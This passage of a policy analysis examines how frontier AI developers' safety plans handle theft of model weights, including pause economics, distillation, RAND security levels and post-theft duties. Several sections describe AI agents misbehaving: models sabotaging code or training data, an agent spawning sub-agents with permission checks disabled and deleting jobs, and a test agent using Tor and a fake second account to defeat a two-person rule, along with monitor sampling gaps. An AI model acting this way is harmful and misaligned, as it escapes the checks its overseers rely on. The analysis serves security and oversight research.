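| Lead at the start | Months of the pause spent ahead, no theft | Months of the pause spent ahead, with theft | Lead destroyed by the theft |
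|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 6 | 3 | 6 months |
| 6 months | 6 | 3 | 3 months |
| 4 months | 4 | 3 | 1 month |
| 2 months | 2 | 2 | None |

A developer with a long lead is in the best position to pause but also has the most to lose if its security fails, whereas one with a short lead loses little to theft because it would have lost its lead during the pause anyway.

The calculation is too favorable to the developer in one respect, because a rival would probably keep improving the stolen model. If it did so at half the developer's normal pace, the developer would end its pause a month and a half behind. The rival may well be slower than that, because the weights come without the training code, the data or the people who understand them.

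The calculation also assumes that everyone knows who is ahead and by how much. A developer that has not noticed the theft still believes it is nine months ahead, and may extend its pause because of a lead it no longer has.

### Clauses that tie delay to rivals

Several safety plans let the developer take fewer precautions if its rivals take fewer. These clauses are meant for a rival that builds a dangerous model itself, and they do not quite fit a rival that steals one.

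Anthropic sets out its commitments in an appendix on competitors. One covers "highly capable" models, which are those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has developed such a model, or will imminently do so, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it must make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed. The duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

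A theft could end this duty under the duty's own terms, but only if Anthropic learned of it, because the clause depends on what the company believes. If Anthropic never noticed the theft, the duty would stay in force, and the company would go on pausing while the thief used the model.

If Anthropic did learn that a rival developer was running its model, the plain reading is that the duty would lapse, because a rival can end Anthropic's lead with a model it did not build. But Anthropic defines neither "competitor" nor "significant lead", which leaves room for other readings. An intelligence service that used the model only for espionage would not be a competitor in the ordinary sense. Anthropic could also argue that a rival with one stolen model was still far behind in its ability to build the next one.

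The lapse would end Anthropic's duty to delay, but it wouldn't oblige the company to resume work. In the same appendix, Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the commitments don't cover. A theft would give it a good reason to pause, at least until it has found and closed the route the thief used. A thief who can copy one model can probably copy the next, and finishing that one sooner would give the thief a better model sooner. The danger that a model might sabotage the company using it would also be the same whether or not somebody else had a copy.

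The argument against staying paused is that if the thief is a hostile state that will keep improving the model, that state will overtake the paused developer, which will lose the ability to help others defend themselves. The strength of this argument depends on how quickly the thief can build on what it took and whether the developer can secure its next model before training it.

A second commitment in Anthropic's appendix applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has highly capable models, or is about to, can show that the risk is contained. Anthropic then promises to match or exceed their protections, and to delay until it does. A competitor running a stolen model with its refusals removed could hardly show that the risk is contained, so this commitment would probably also stop applying. In a third commitment, Anthropic promises a significant effort to adopt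 any clearly better protection that a competitor has introduced at similar cost, but not necessarily a delay. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which of these situations it is in.

A related problem arises in Anthropic's regular risk reports. If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because other companies' models create the danger anyway, it must also describe how its own models and protections compare with theirs, how the comparison affected its decision, the benefits of going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The policy defines this reasoning by reference to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but does not settle how to count a stolen copy of Claude, which is not another company's system and whose theft Anthropic might have avoided. If Anthropic counted the copy as part of the background risk, it would be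 treating its own security failure as a reason to proceed.

OpenAI has a narrower clause in its 2025 Preparedness Framework. It may adjust the safeguards it requires in one area of risk if another frontier developer has developed or released a model at the High or Critical threshold without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm this rigorously, and it may go ahead only on three conditions:

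- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it acknowledges the change publicly;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

This clause would cover a company that published a stolen model, but not an intelligence service that kept one to itself, since the service would have neither developed nor released anything. If a company did publish the model, the third condition would be easy to meet, because a thief may have no safeguards at all, so the first would have to be the main constraint. Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI uses "safeguards" to include security controls. On that reading, the clause would allow OpenAI to lower the protection of its own weights because a rival had protected its model badly, provided this did not add to the risk. That condition seems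 hard to meet for a model that the rival did not have.

OpenAI's framework directs the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The halt ends when OpenAI has decided what that standard is and met it, regardless of who else has a similar model. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it had not done so when it said that Astra might be Critical. Eleven days later, on 18 August 2026, it announced that it was rewriting the document, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported.

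Google DeepMind's framework is looser than either. The company can depart from its own recommendations without an exemption, so it could change course whether or not a theft elsewhere triggered one.

| Clause | What has to happen first | What the developer may then do | Would a theft count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, when in the lead | Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead | End the delay | Probably, if Anthropic knows about it and the thief is a rival developer |
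| Anthropic, when competitors are careful | Anthropic lacks strong evidence that all of them can contain the risk | Proceed without matching them | Probably, if a competitor runs the stolen model without safeguards |
| OpenAI, marginal risk | Another frontier developer has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI confirms it | Lower its safeguards in that area, on three conditions | Only if another developer builds on or releases the stolen model |
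| Google DeepMind | Nothing | Depart from its recommended security level | No clause to trigger |

### Whether rivals would catch up anyway

One objection is that a theft hardly matters, because rivals soon match any leading model on their own. The evidence for a short lag is fairly good. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek put its V4 model about three to six months behind the leading models in its own technical report.

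Open-weight models are free to download, so with a lag of four months, anyone, including a thief with no AI programme, could get a comparable model by waiting that long. A thief who stole a model on its release day and needed a month to get it running would gain about three months. That is a serious advantage in cyberattacks, where defenders may need those months to repair their software, but a smaller one in a project that takes years.

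The objection is weakest for the models that a pause is meant to protect, because estimates of the lag cover only models that outsiders can test. A finished model that its developer holds back is ahead of the best public model, so a thief who takes it gains more than the measured lag. Suppose a developer holds a model back for six months, and open-weight models match it four months after release. A thief who copied it on the first day would have it ten months before open-weight models caught up. Rivals making independent progress might match it earlier, even before its release, which would put the thief's advantage nearer four months.

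An average lag also doesn't show whether open-weight models have caught up in a particular dangerous skill. A lead of a given length contains more progress when AI advances faster. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and at that pace a four-month lead would contain as much progress as eight months does now.

Someone who steals a model's weights only has to run the model, while a developer trying to catch up also has to train one. DeepSeek found training the harder step. Lawfare reported that its V4 was significantly late because the company tried to train the model on Huawei's chips, failed, and went back to chips from the American company Nvidia. A Chinese blogger said V4 handles only text because DeepSeek was short of computing power and money. But DeepSeek does run the finished model on Huawei's chips.

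### Copying through a model's answers

Rivals catch up as fast as they do partly because of distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body that several leading developers founded, describes the method as a cheap way to move skills from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student" with minimal loss of performance. The brief distinguishes authorised distillation from the adversarial kind.

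On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distill American AI models. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said they had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reported that the agencies also described how the companies spread millions of requests across different accounts and platforms. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* noted that the advisory matched each company with the models it had targeted.

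Billions of tokens are few compared with a full training run. Even the small models in the data-filtering study by O'Brien and colleagues each trained on 550 billion. This suggests that the copied answers mostly improve particular skills in models the companies have trained themselves. Distillation saves a rival some of the work, but the rival still needs chips and engineers for the rest.

It is uncertain how closely distilled models match the original. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in an April 2026 memo that distillation lets foreign companies release products that appear to perform comparably on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. If the models only appear comparable, the true lag is longer than it looks from test scores, and the original weights are worth more to a thief.

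Distillation requires access to a model's answers, so delaying a release prevents it even if the developer does nothing else. The exception is leaks through contractors or early customers. Once the model is public, the developer has to rely on spotting accounts used for distillation, which has not worked well. A House committee's report found that Chinese users had kept their access through proxies, resellers and foreign intermediaries after American companies tightened their controls, ASIS International reported. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that technical defences had proved insufficient and that the government should move to trade restrictions and sanctions.

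A developer that pauses before release can keep its lead over rivals that train on its model's answers, but only while the weights stay secret. Because the pause blocks this kind of distillation, theft becomes the quickest remaining way to obtain the model.

### Stolen methods

Weight security does even less to protect methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways for attackers to obtain these methods, which they call algorithmic insights. A developer can lock away a weights file, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's memories. The insights remain in all these places during a pause. Researchers also keep talking, and some may leave for a rival because they dislike waiting.

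There is also public evidence of this kind of theft, but none of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five cumulative levels of protection, similar to RAND's security levels for weights. The main idea is to divide up knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete insight. The first two levels mostly extend ordinary company practice. The third adds formal information classification, separated networks, and checks on insiders and suppliers. At the top two levels, developers might need isolated facilities, intensive staff vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of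 these measures could take years and need government help. The researchers leave each organisation to judge which insights justify the burden.

A developer can limit access to weights and still let its scientists discuss their work, but keeping their ideas secret means restricting those discussions, and so the research itself. A developer might accept that for a few of its most valuable methods but is unlikely to accept it for everything, so some of its knowledge will reach rivals even if its weights are never stolen.

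Stolen methods and distillation shorten the lead, L, while stolen weights reduce it to zero as soon as the thief can run them. Good weight security prevents that sudden loss, but rivals can still catch up through their own work, distillation and stolen methods. At the current lag, weight security can therefore protect about four months of a released model's lead over open-weight models, and perhaps more for a model held back. Developers that also limit distillation and guard their methods would have a longer lead to protect.

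### Calls for a slower pace

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. According to the Indian news agency ANI, he set out three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, promised to match it.

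Weight security affects each of the three steps, though it is not one of them. Evaluators inside a company could check whether a model the company says it has held back is stored on an isolated network or on a busy research team's servers. Coordination between companies gives them less reason to guard their weights against each other, as Anthropic's industry recommendations already allow.

With companies and states outside the agreement, the importance of weight security depends on how long the slowdown lasts. If outsiders are four months behind and the leading companies slow down for two months, the outsiders can catch up only by stealing something, so whether the leaders stay ahead depends largely on weight security. If the leaders stop for a year, the outsiders will probably catch up through their own work, even if security is perfect. A slowdown that long needs the outsiders to join,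 which is the purpose of Amodei's third step.

The leading companies would also have less to guard if they slowed down by delaying training instead of release. If ten companies each finished a dangerous model and kept it from the public, they would have ten more sets of weights to protect for as long as the slowdown lasted.

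## What developers concede about attackers backed by a state

A slowdown among the leading companies would leave their weights exposed to any state that did not join it. Anthropic and Microsoft have both conceded that current security is not good enough against the strongest attackers. Other developers have set security goals without dates or have not named the attackers they mean to stop. The table sorts statements from the developers' published safety plans and related documents, using the 2025 versions for every company except Anthropic and OpenAI.

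| Developer | Statement | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 does not aim to stop state programmes that target the company, or staff with access to the weights | Attackers declared out of scope |
| Anthropic | Roughly SL4 for novel weapons and automated research, as advice to the whole industry | Goal without a date |
| Anthropic | The strongest protections may be impossible without collective action and governments | Request for help |
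| xAI | Security stops motivated attackers without state backing | States out of scope by implication |
| Microsoft | Strongest protections for critical-risk models, though security practices are not yet mature enough | Admission, without a date for closing the gap |
| Google DeepMind | Roughly SL4 for models that could automate an AI research team | Recommendation without a date |
| Meta | Critical-risk models as secure as is feasible and commercially practicable | No attacker named |
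| OpenAI | Encryption, access controls and monitoring for unreleased weights | Insiders named, but no class of outsider |
| Amazon | Protection against unauthorised access to weights | No attacker named |

Anthropic has published two long reports on the risks of its own models and a dated list of security goals, so most of the publicly known weaknesses are Anthropic's. The table can't show weaknesses that Anthropic's rivals haven't disclosed, so it gives no reason to think they are better protected.

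### Whom ASL-3 leaves out

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic named three groups that ASL-3 is not meant to stop:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, for example by inventing new methods of attack or by recruiting an employee;
- about ten groups outside government that have a state's resources or backing and can build new attacks on zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's maker does not know about;
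- sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic calls an insider "sophisticated" if they have persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The word is misleading because the definition depends on a person's job rather than their skill, so it covers an ordinary engineer with a grudge. A developer could therefore meet ASL-3 in full without being able to stop that engineer, and so fall short of RAND's SL3, which is supposed to stop them.

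Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes state attackers only when they specifically target the company or use methods such as new chains of zero-days. ASL-3 should still stop an intelligence service that scans thousands of companies for known weaknesses, because the service is not targeting Anthropic specifically. Anthropic wrote that defending against the excluded attackers would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

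In May 2025, Anthropic widened the insider exclusion so that ASL-3 no longer required protection against anyone whose job gave them a way to the weights, whatever their motive. Anthropic describes this in its log as a minor revision to a footnote, which understates its effect.

### Why Anthropic ranks jailbreaks above theft

Whether these exclusions are acceptable depends on how much harm would come from theft. In the February report, Anthropic listed eight ways someone trying to make a known biological weapon might get prolonged help from its models, and published seven. It ranked a publicly known jailbreak first. Far more people can use a public jailbreak than can steal a model.

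Two of the published routes involve theft of the weights, either by the would-be weapon maker or by someone else who makes an unguarded version widely available. Anthropic considered both unlikely. For the second, it reasoned that the thief would also have to spread the model without Anthropic noticing and acting to shut it down.

The evidence for prioritizing jailbreaks is mixed. In 2025 Anthropic expected that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on at most 10 to 20 percent of days. By February 2026 it knew of none that had been available in more than six months. But it admitted that fixing the jailbreaks testers reported privately had taken longer than it hoped.

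A stolen copy is worth much more to a persistent misuser than an occasional jailbreak, so the comparison depends on more than likelihood. If a project needs 60 days of help and a jailbreak works on one day in five to ten, the project takes 300 to 600 days with jailbreaks and 60 with a stolen copy. Most jailbreaks also make the answers worse.

Anthropic's point about shutting down an unguarded version is weak, because closing a website does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. The two published routes also omit the case where a thief quietly sells the model to a few buyers. Anthropic redacted one of its eight routes, so outsiders can't tell whether it considered that case.

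The ranking makes most sense for amateurs and known weapons. It does not apply to novel weapons, where Anthropic worries about moderately well-resourced programmes. International agreements prohibit such programmes, but Anthropic cites a US State Department report as credible evidence that some operate in secret. A secret state programme is much more likely than a lone amateur to have skilled hackers, and may be one of the attackers that ASL-3 excludes.

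In February, Anthropic relied on the limits of Claude Opus 4.6, rather than on security, to keep this second risk low. It judged the model unable to help experts design new weapons. The only protection it listed was continued testing of what its models could do. It had also left some dangerous material out of the model's training, but thought a sophisticated thief could plausibly undo this by fine-tuning. The argument from limited ability gets weaker with each model, as Anthropic's June assessment of Mythos 5 showed, and this makes the exclusion of states more important.

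### Sabotage and insiders

Anthropic's analysis of models that do research inside the company concentrates on sabotage by the model itself. It covers eight ways Claude might do lasting damage, including planting hidden flaws in code and tampering with the training data of later models. Preventing weight theft would not help against most of them.

But theft matters for research models too. In the same report, Anthropic warned that automated research under human control could disrupt the balance of power between nations. A state could cause such a disruption with a stolen copy of a model that follows its users' instructions.

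Monitoring built to catch sabotage could also catch a thief, particularly an employee who uses AI agents to steal. According to rud.is, one monitor of Anthropic's internal traffic in August 2026 checked all the reasoning that models produced in the most common agent software. Another checked 25% of the consequential actions of common coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models used tools. The security incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for misalignment risk all happened in that last category.

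Sampling rates matter because a harmful project usually takes many steps. Suppose a monitor samples actions independently and recognises 90% of the harmful ones in its sample, and an agent must take 20 harmful actions to finish its project. The probability of catching at least one would be above 99% if the monitor sampled 25% of actions, but about 3.5% if it sampled 0.2%.

In one such failure that Anthropic described, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletion. It believes the agent made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. An agent that quietly copied files would have left no such sign, although limits on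 outgoing data might still have stopped it.

Anthropic says it now has controls that would very likely have prevented the permission checks from being switched off. Its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

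### The controls Anthropic has in place

Anthropic listed ten notable controls on weights in February. Some were on its earlier list of plans, such as requiring a colleague's approval for access and allowing only approved software. Others slow a thief down. The company limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments, blocks copying weights to storage outside its own perimeter, and makes privileged accounts log in again every hour. It also rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, so a stolen login is of little use on the thief's own computers.

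Six of these ten controls mainly stop outsiders who impersonate an employee, bring in malicious software or move from one part of the network to another. An employee with approved access, sitting at an approved computer, has already passed them. The other four, which are the second approval, the limit on outgoing data, the storage restriction and central monitoring, would still obstruct that employee. An insider who wanted the weights would have to recruit or mislead the approver, then move the file slowly enough to escape notice.

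According to rud.is, the August report also lists ten controls, but Anthropic attached caveats to six of them and redacted the caveats without identifying the six. The redaction is reasonable because the caveats could show thieves where the gaps are, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether, for example, the second approval applies to every copy of the weights or only to most of them.

Anthropic gave reasons to expect the problem to get harder. It is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and models are improving faster than defences. The February report shows that the company already spreads its weights widely, serving Opus 4.6 directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If each of four hosts had an independent 2% chance per year of losing the weights, the chance of at least one loss would be about 7.8%.

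### What SL5 would take

Anthropic lacks the protections against the strongest states that RAND placed at SL5 and, in part, SL4. In a February 2026 post explaining why it had rewritten its policy, Anthropic quoted RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic said it had introduced its ASL-3 protections alone and at reasonable cost. But it had never properly defined ASL-4 and ASL-5, and it thought some of the protections it had sketched for them might be impossible without collective action. It wrote that defining these levels loosely enough to comply easily would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

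SL5 is hard to achieve partly because of the measures RAND asks for, such as eight independent layers of defence and supervised access for everyone. It is also hard because the attackers it has to stop, which RAND classes as OC5, are years ahead of public knowledge. A company can't test its defences against their methods without help from people who know those methods, and in practice those people work for intelligence services.

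Isolation would change how a developer works, because researchers constantly download outside code, send results to each other and use agents that need the internet. The plan for the experiment Anthropic began in April 2026 included simulating "green lines", a small number of limited remote connections into an otherwise closed network. Thiergart and colleagues' standard for SL5 is a first formal version for developers to build towards, but a company would still have to reorganise its research around it.

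Developers are reluctant largely because isolation would slow their research. If it slowed research by 20%, work that now takes 12 months would take 15, and a developer with a four-month lead would lose three months of it in a year. If losing the lead were the only harm from theft, isolation would be worthwhile only if the chance of theft that year were above 75%. With a 5% slowdown, the developer would lose about 19 days, and the break-even chance would fall to roughly 16%.

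Theft does other harm, including whatever the thief does with the model. Most of that harm falls on the public, while the slowdown falls entirely on the developer. A company weighing only its own position would therefore choose less security than the public needs. Requiring every leading developer to adopt the same isolation would remove the disadvantage against domestic rivals, but not against foreign ones.

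Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, already runs on isolated networks. It is available on Amazon's clouds for US Secret and Top Secret information, and Anthropic says users can reach it only from approved locations. So isolated inference is feasible when the government accredits the network and customers are willing to travel to it. No one has tried this with training or ordinary research, which need far more outside connections. Anthropic also said in February that it did not monitor how people used Claude Gov, so in this case isolation made it harder for the company to detect misuse.

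### Anthropic's prototypes and deadlines

Anthropic has reported on two "moonshot" security projects in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a secure research environment and a way to verify inference.

The secure research environment was a small-scale imitation of Anthropic's main workflows under extreme security, intended to identify which components the company would need and how much productivity it would lose. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on ordinary hardening first. It added that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed".

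In October the company reported that it had broadly achieved the substance of this goal. It had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them, listed the controls it would need, and started using some of them regularly. It planned to run some inference systems in isolation in the near future, a more optimistic position than it had taken in May.

The version of the goal in Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of completed and replaced targets, also included a commitment to simulate matching physical security. Anthropic did little on that part and prioritised other work. On the same day, it added data-centre security to its list of hardening goals, which are due later. The company still marked the goal as completed and has not published how much the prototypes reduced productivity.

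The other project, inference verification, now has a prototype that checks that answers from the live service come from one specific set of weights. Anthropic also signs all its internal token traffic, so tampering should be detectable, and the signing has already detected one very rare and harmless fault. Anthropic designed inference verification against attackers who alter a model after training, either to sabotage the company or to make the model serve their own ends. It does not stop an intruder from copying the weights from storage. If the check is strict enough to detect unlikely tokens, it might make stolen weights harder to hide in a model's answers, the problem that Rinberg and colleagues studied.

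The dates do not line up well:

| Date | Event or target |
|---|---|
| 5 May 2026 | Anthropic doubts that isolated networks are feasible within one to two years, or before about May 2027 to May 2028 |
| 19 October 2026 | It grades both prototypes as broadly achieved |
| 1 January 2027 | Target for central records of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for threats |
| Early 2027 | Earliest time at which it thinks its AI could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate top research teams |
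| 1 July 2027 | Target for a strong majority of its planned security improvements |

Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by the time its models can automate research. But the hardening goal, the one most directly aimed at protecting weights, is due up to six months after the earliest date Anthropic gives for such models. Even if Anthropic meets every goal, it will have only prototypes of the strongest protections.

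"Plausible as soon as early 2027" is an early bound rather than a forecast, and Anthropic's tests give some reason to think automated research will arrive later. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic assessed the model as well below its human researchers and engineers, and METR's testing was consistent with that. The mismatch will do no harm if automated research arrives in 2028, but a developer can't count on that, because much of the work on isolation takes longer than the warning the developer is likely to get.

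### How secure developers are now, and whether SL4 is enough

Outsiders must rely on developers' estimates and stated aims because they have no measured security levels. According to rud.is, Anthropic estimated in its August 2026 report that no frontier developer, itself included, could stop sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks. Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' systems and benefits if its own gap looks normal, so the estimate is much better evidence about Anthropic than about the others. Microsoft's admission about its own practices is consistent with the estimate.

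Anthropic's stated aim is close to SL3 on RAND's scale against outsiders and below SL3 against employees. Its current level may be lower, because a company can aim to stop an attacker and still fail.

For models that can automate research, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends only roughly SL4 security, though its aim is that theft should not make even users backed by a top-tier state much more dangerous. RAND reserves protection against such a state's top-priority operations for SL5, so the recommendation is consistent with the aim only if no state would use one of those operations to steal AI weights.

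A state might not use a top-priority operation to steal model weights. Such operations are scarce, and a government may prefer to use them against an enemy's military communications. It may also expect to match the model within months, or to get what it needs through distillation and hiring. SL4 is closer to what companies can achieve, and demanding SL5 might lead them to give up on both.

However, Anthropic announced in 2026 that investors had valued it at $965 billion, nearly a thousand times the $1 billion that RAND allows for an OC5 operation. Stolen weights would not give a state the company's customers, staff or computers. But a model that could double the pace of AI research would be among the most valuable secrets any company has held, and a state that believed a rival government would soon have it might make stealing it its top priority. Anthropic describes the research moonshots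 as preparation for the best-resourced attackers, so it evidently does not treat SL4 as the end point.

SL4 would also let some standard state operations through, so it would do far more against a few attempts than against a sustained campaign.

### How AI moves the attacker scale

RAND sorted attackers by people, time, money and access, and AI can replace some of the people and time. RAND gives a criminal syndicate ten professionals for "several months". If that means four months, the syndicate has 40 person-months, compared with 1,200 for a standard state operation. Agents that made each criminal 30 times as productive would close that labour gap, but they would not provide the state's other advantages, such as its intelligence services, its legal power over suppliers or its ability to put someone inside a data centre.

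There is evidence that the gap in skill, at least, is closing. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) argued that AI is more dangerous when it speeds up every stage of an attack and lets people attack more targets with fewer resources than when it writes exploits. CyberScoop summarised the report as finding that AI had removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers once held over lone criminals. The report's cases included Chinese undergraduates who ran a workshop for producing exploits. All the cases involve people who used Claude and got caught, so they are weak evidence of how common such attacks are or how the best state hackers work.

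*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched a year of real attacks that used AI against ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods. It found patterns that undermine the usual practice of judging an attacker's danger by technical sophistication or range of techniques, which RAND's classes partly rely on.

Anthropic's ASL-3 excludes non-state groups able to build new zero-day attacks, which Anthropic estimated at about ten. That exclusion is small only while the ability is rare. If AI lets 100 groups do the same, ASL-3 would exclude many more attackers even if its text stayed the same. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber helped produce working attacks on hundreds of previously unknown Linux flaws, which suggests that the ability will not stay rare once comparable models spread.

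The UK AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026 gave an example of the methods involved. In the most serious case, according to rud.is, an agent searched for a target by keyword and picked the wrong one. It then registered accounts through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, to get round sign-up checks. It submitted a genuine bug fix with a malicious program hidden inside from one account and approved the change from another.

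That last step is an attack on the two-person rule, which Anthropic also uses to control access to weights. An agent could fake a second volunteer on an open-source project because nobody there checks identities, but faking a second Anthropic employee would be much harder because it would require a hardware key and an approved device. However, many of the packages a developer depends on have only the weaker form of the rule, without identity checks, and a compromised package is one way to get past the stronger form. The models ran without their usual safeguards, so the test measured what an unrestricted model might try, and the agent chose its target badly.

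More attacks also raise the risk of theft even if each one is no more likely to succeed. Tripling the 100 attempts in the earlier illustration, each with a 1% chance of success, raises the chance that at least one succeeds from about 63% to about 95%. To get back to 63%, the defender would have to cut the chance per attempt by two-thirds.

Defenders can use the same models to work faster. Anthropic built an automated system to find jailbreaks and compared it with the bounty programme that pays outsiders to find them. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and it took one to two days, while the humans had taken weeks or months. Anthropic also plans to automate investigations of cyberattacks and has extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations.

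Defenders have an advantage when they can search their own code first, with a better model and full access to the source. They lose it when a fix takes months to reach every machine, when the weakness is in a supplier's systems, or when the attacker bribes an employee. AI does not make people harder to bribe, but it may make bribed employees easier to catch if the company logs what its employees and agents do with the weights and reads the logs.

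### What governments have contributed

When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, it hoped that by the time models became truly dangerous, it could work with governments on protections no company could build alone. In February 2026 it judged that governments had moved slowly and that politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and this was part of its case for dropping the unconditional promise to pause.

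Governments have contributed a little since then, mostly testing and warnings. The UK institute has tested models from several companies by attacking them, and it gave Anthropic examples of simulated sabotage to test its internal monitoring. The monitor caught all 37, although Anthropic described them as simple. American agencies and members of Congress have made accusations and asked questions. The laws in California and the European Union do not set a security level.

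RAND had a different kind of help in mind. A company trying to reach SL5 would need to know how foreign intelligence services attack, vet staff more deeply than an ordinary employer can, and buy hardware from suppliers that someone with authority has checked. The accredited clouds that host Claude Gov come closest, but the government built them to protect its own secrets, so they protect the model only incidentally.

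In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that frontier developers answer to a government agency with the power to act on the results of their safety tests. Its next two policy goals, due in December 2026 and January 2027, concern independent evaluators inside companies and the pace of AI development, and neither includes a request for help protecting weights.

A company might hesitate to ask for government help even if it were available. Agencies that know how to defend weights also know how to steal them, so a developer that lets them into its systems has to trust them not to. Foreign customers and allied governments would have to trust the agencies too. A government that vets a developer's staff also gains influence over who may work there. These are real drawbacks, but a developer that refuses help because of them still has to defend its weights against foreign intelligence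 services.

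## What each plan would have to change after a theft

Governments could also help after a theft, but neither they nor the developers have published much about what they would do. Suppose that on day 0 a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a model that can do the work of an AI research team and can exploit unknown software flaws by itself. These abilities put the model above the highest thresholds in the plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The developer uses the model internally and has given a few customers access. The thief keeps its copy secret and nobody is visibly hurt. On day 60 the developer discovers the theft.

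### The same theft under three plans

None of the three plans contains a procedure for a theft of model weights. Under each plan, the developer's usage safeguards would still work against everyone except the thief, so the theft would be no reason to switch them off.

Anthropic would not even have broken its main security promise, because ASL-3 does not aim to stop a state that targets the company.

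The theft would have more effect on Anthropic's duty to disclose. Anthropic recommends that developers be able to argue that theft of such a model would not make even a top-tier state much more dangerous. Nobody could argue that about this model after day 60. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the recommendation, but its Risk Reports must discuss whether Anthropic meets it and how well its security works, so an honest report could hardly leave out the theft.

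But the report might come late. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and each need only cover events up to a cutoff date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic discovered the theft just after a cutoff date, the public might not learn of it for another seven months, or nine months after the theft. Anthropic must analyse risks sooner if it releases a significantly more capable model, or if it finds that an internal model poses much greater risks than those it has already analysed. It might treat a theft as such a finding, but the policy doesn't require it to.

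Anthropic could also redact the theft from the public version, since it may withhold details to protect public safety, but it would have to say that it had redacted something. If the redaction kept outside experts from judging the risk, Anthropic would also have to show the report to an external reviewer, because the stolen model can automate research. The reviewer could not reveal the redacted information but could publicly disagree with Anthropic's conclusions. At least 200 employees would see the unredacted report, which would make an open espionage case harder to keep confidential.

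Anthropic has a duty to delay development while it holds a clear lead, but it could probably drop that duty if a rival developer stole the weights. The blogger thezvi argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewritten policy left "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases", because Anthropic promises a good argument and then judges that argument itself. On this reading, a theft would cancel few promises because few remain. That is fair about releases but undervalues the reporting duties, which are harder to meet after a theft.

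In 2024 Anthropic said it planned to introduce security controls including manual monitoring of access to weights, backed by recurring automated checks, and "response playbooks" for investigating alerts. These would help staff find the thief's route, but they don't cover management's decisions about whether to continue training, whom to warn or what to do about customers. Anthropic says in its roadmap that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", so it has good reason to plan for a successful theft.

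OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework comes slightly closer to covering a theft of model weights. It requires round-the-clock staff to respond to security incidents. It also requires a new assessment when OpenAI changes how it deploys a model so much that the existing reports no longer apply, such as by releasing its weights. A theft changes the risk in a similar way, but OpenAI would not have chosen it, so the rule doesn't clearly apply.

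The framework also doesn't specify whether OpenAI would have to halt development of a Critical model again after a theft. OpenAI would already have decided that its security met the Critical standard, and the theft would show that it was not good enough against this attacker. OpenAI has not committed to stopping again, though that is the obvious reading of the framework. The stage-by-stage reviews it described in November 2026 don't resolve this, because a theft can happen between them. OpenAI could lower its own safeguards under its clause on rivals only if another developer released the stolen model or built on it.

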